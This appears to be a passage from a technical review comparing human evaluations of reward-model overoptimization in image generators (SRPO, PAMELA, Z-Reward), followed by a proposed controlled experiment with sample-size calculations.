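reward = score with wanted words − score with unwanted words

If HPSv2.1 adds two points to reddish pictures whatever the prompt, the subtraction removes those points. Human annotators rated pictures made from 500 prompts:

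| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| SRPO without the subtraction | 0.294 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 29.4% |

Every ordinary method raised the score and lowered the share of excellent pictures, which is a clear case of overoptimization. SRPO left the score unchanged and increased that share more than fivefold. Part of this gain probably came from aiming for realism and detail, both of which the annotators judged. Even so, a developer can reduce overoptimization a great deal without modelling individual raters, so a fair test of plural targets has to keep the optimization procedure the same.

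### Pictures made for the viewer and for other people

PAMELA's user study is the most direct evidence so far, because the judges were the people whose tastes the predictor had learned. Maerten and colleagues ran their prompt search for 18 prompts and six users, and also ran it with HPSv3 and Q-Align as the reward. The users then chose which of two pictures made from the same starting prompt they preferred, without knowing how either was made.

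The study collected 7,650 comparisons. Maerten and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to them and reported the results as Elo scores, which convert to win rates as follows:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

| Picture | Elo score | Win rate against the unoptimized picture |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for the viewer with PAMELA | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimized for another user with PAMELA | 1038 | 53% |
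| Unoptimized | 1016 | 50% |
| Optimized with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimized with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Optimizing for the two pooled models made the pictures worse, even though the search was short and changed only the prompt. Maerten and colleagues describe the results as oversaturated and generic, and say that Q-Align's pictures also lost realism and strayed from the prompt. PAMELA's pictures were better than the originals on both gold rewards, the target person's judgment and the other users' judgment. We can't tell from the scores how the least satisfied user felt.

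Personalization explains only part of this difference. Pictures made for the viewer lead HPSv3's by 106 points, and pictures made for someone else still lead by 79, about three quarters of that advantage. The other 27 points correspond to a 54% win rate for pictures made for the viewer over pictures made for someone else.

Those 27 points are the best estimate of the value of matching the picture to the viewer, because both sides of that comparison used the same model and search. The other 79 points have several possible causes. PAMELA's training data included pictures from Flux 2, and the search used a version of Flux 2 to make its pictures. HPSv3 and Q-Align are older than Flux 2, so this kind of picture was new to them. PAMELA also has a different encoder and was trained on paintings and photographs as well as generated pictures. Q-Align does not use the prompt, so the search could raise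 its score with pictures that don't match the prompt. Training on individual ratings may also have helped, but the study cannot separate its effect from the others.

All six users were in PAMELA's training data, where each person had rated hundreds of pictures. The personal advantage might be smaller for new users, since the predictor was less accurate on disputed pairs for users outside the training data. It might also be smaller for typical users if Maerten and colleagues chose these six because their tastes differed, as they did when comparing individual users in other steering tests.

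The study is smaller than its number of comparisons suggests, because one person's answers tend to resemble one another and extra answers from the same people add little information about anyone else. If true win rates varied between people with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between two answers from one person, six people could never provide more information about the wider population than 120 independent comparisons, however many pairs they judged. The margin of error would be about 9 points, so the win rate among users in general could easily be 50% or 60% rather than the observed 54%.

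The study also tested only one strength of optimization for each reward. PAMELA's pictures were still better than the originals after a search of up to 100 pictures, but the study doesn't show whether a weaker search would have produced better ones, or how well PAMELA would work as a reward for fine-tuning.

### Z-Reward as a training signal

Jin and colleagues tested much heavier optimization with Z-Reward. They trained a generator against it for 10,000 iterations by passing the gradient of its expected scores back through the denoising steps. Professional annotators then compared the new generator with the original on 400 prompts not used in training, and marked each new picture as better, the same or worse.

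The new generator had a net advantage of 41.3%, which is the share of better pictures minus the share of worse ones. For example, 60% of its pictures could have been better, 21.3% the same and 18.7% worse. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 50% + 41.3%/2, or about 71%, whatever the number of ties.

The result shows that people can still prefer a generator to the original after it has been trained against Z-Reward for a long time. It cannot show that a score distribution resists overoptimization better than a single score, because annotators compared only these two generators, and there was none trained in the same way on a scalar reward model.

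Even that comparison would not have tested a plural target. Z-Reward's distribution mainly represents the model's uncertainty, and the generator learned only from the distribution's mean, a single number. Jin and colleagues attribute the steady improvement to the "dense and informative gradient signals" that score distributions provide, but a reward model that outputs one number can also supply gradients, as HPSv2.1 did for several of the methods Shen and colleagues tested.

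The human evaluation covered only the final generator. Z-Reward's scores rose throughout training, but a proxy reward also rises during overoptimization. Having annotators compare generators saved at several points in training could have shown whether people's preference was still growing at the end or had peaked earlier.

### An experiment that varies only the target

PAMELA and its rivals differ in their training pictures, encoder and target, and Z-Reward had no scalar rival. Wang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test when they converted one model's scores into win rates, but they changed the procedure and not the target. The following experiment would change the target alone:

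1. Have 80 people each rate 400 pictures from a current generator, with 16 people per picture. This gives 32,000 ratings of 2,000 pictures. Add some repeats to measure noise.
2. Train three output heads (small networks that turn features into scores) on the same fixed encoder and the same ratings. One predicts each picture's average rating, one its score distribution and one each person's rating.
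3. Optimize the same prompts from the same starting noise against each head. Use the distribution head twice, once with its mean as the reward and once with a cautious reward such as the 20th percentile.
4. Repeat this at several strengths, starting with the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 pictures. Then use a gradient search over the starting noise and save pictures at several points.
5. Ask the 80 people to compare the results without knowing which head produced them. Include the unoptimized picture and pictures made for other users. Have a panel of new people rate all the pictures and mark visible defects.

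The gradient search is necessary because best-of-n selection optimizes only weakly. The KL divergence of the selected pictures from the original generator is at most about ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4 and 4.5 for n = 256, so generating 64 times as many pictures raises this limit only about sevenfold. Searching over noise also avoids fine-tuning a separate generator for each of the 80 people.

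The researcher needs about 780 independent comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 55% from 50% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Detecting PAMELA's 54% would take about 1,220. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, then 20 comparisons from each of 80 people provide as much information as about 820 independent ones, just enough to detect a 55% win rate.

That number of comparisons is enough to show that people prefer one head's pictures at a single strength of optimization. To show resistance to overoptimization, a researcher must also find that the per-user head's lead over the average head grows as optimization gets heavier. Detecting a rise from 55% under light optimization to 60% under heavy optimization would require about 1,530 independent comparisons at each strength, for a total roughly four times the earlier number.

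| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The per-user head leads by the same margin at every strength | Knowing the viewer's taste helps, but does not protect against overoptimization |
| People's liking keeps rising with the per-user head after it has peaked with the average head | Per-user targets resist overoptimization |
| Liking peaks earlier with the per-user head | Mistakes from having few ratings per person outweigh the closer target |
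| People like pictures made for others as much as their own | The per-user head has not captured useful private taste, even if its pictures beat the average head's |
| Only the cautious reward delays the peak | The benefit comes from using the spread, not just from predicting it |
| The cautious reward helps the panel's least satisfied members but not the target users | Caution is suppressing pictures that some people would love |
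| Liking falls at the same strength with every head, and the same defects appear | The heads share a blind spot, probably in the encoder |

If the last result occurred, the researcher could repeat the experiment with a second encoder and use the lower of the two scores as the reward. If the fall then came later, the shared encoder would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the researcher would next collect ratings of the defective pictures and retrain all the heads.
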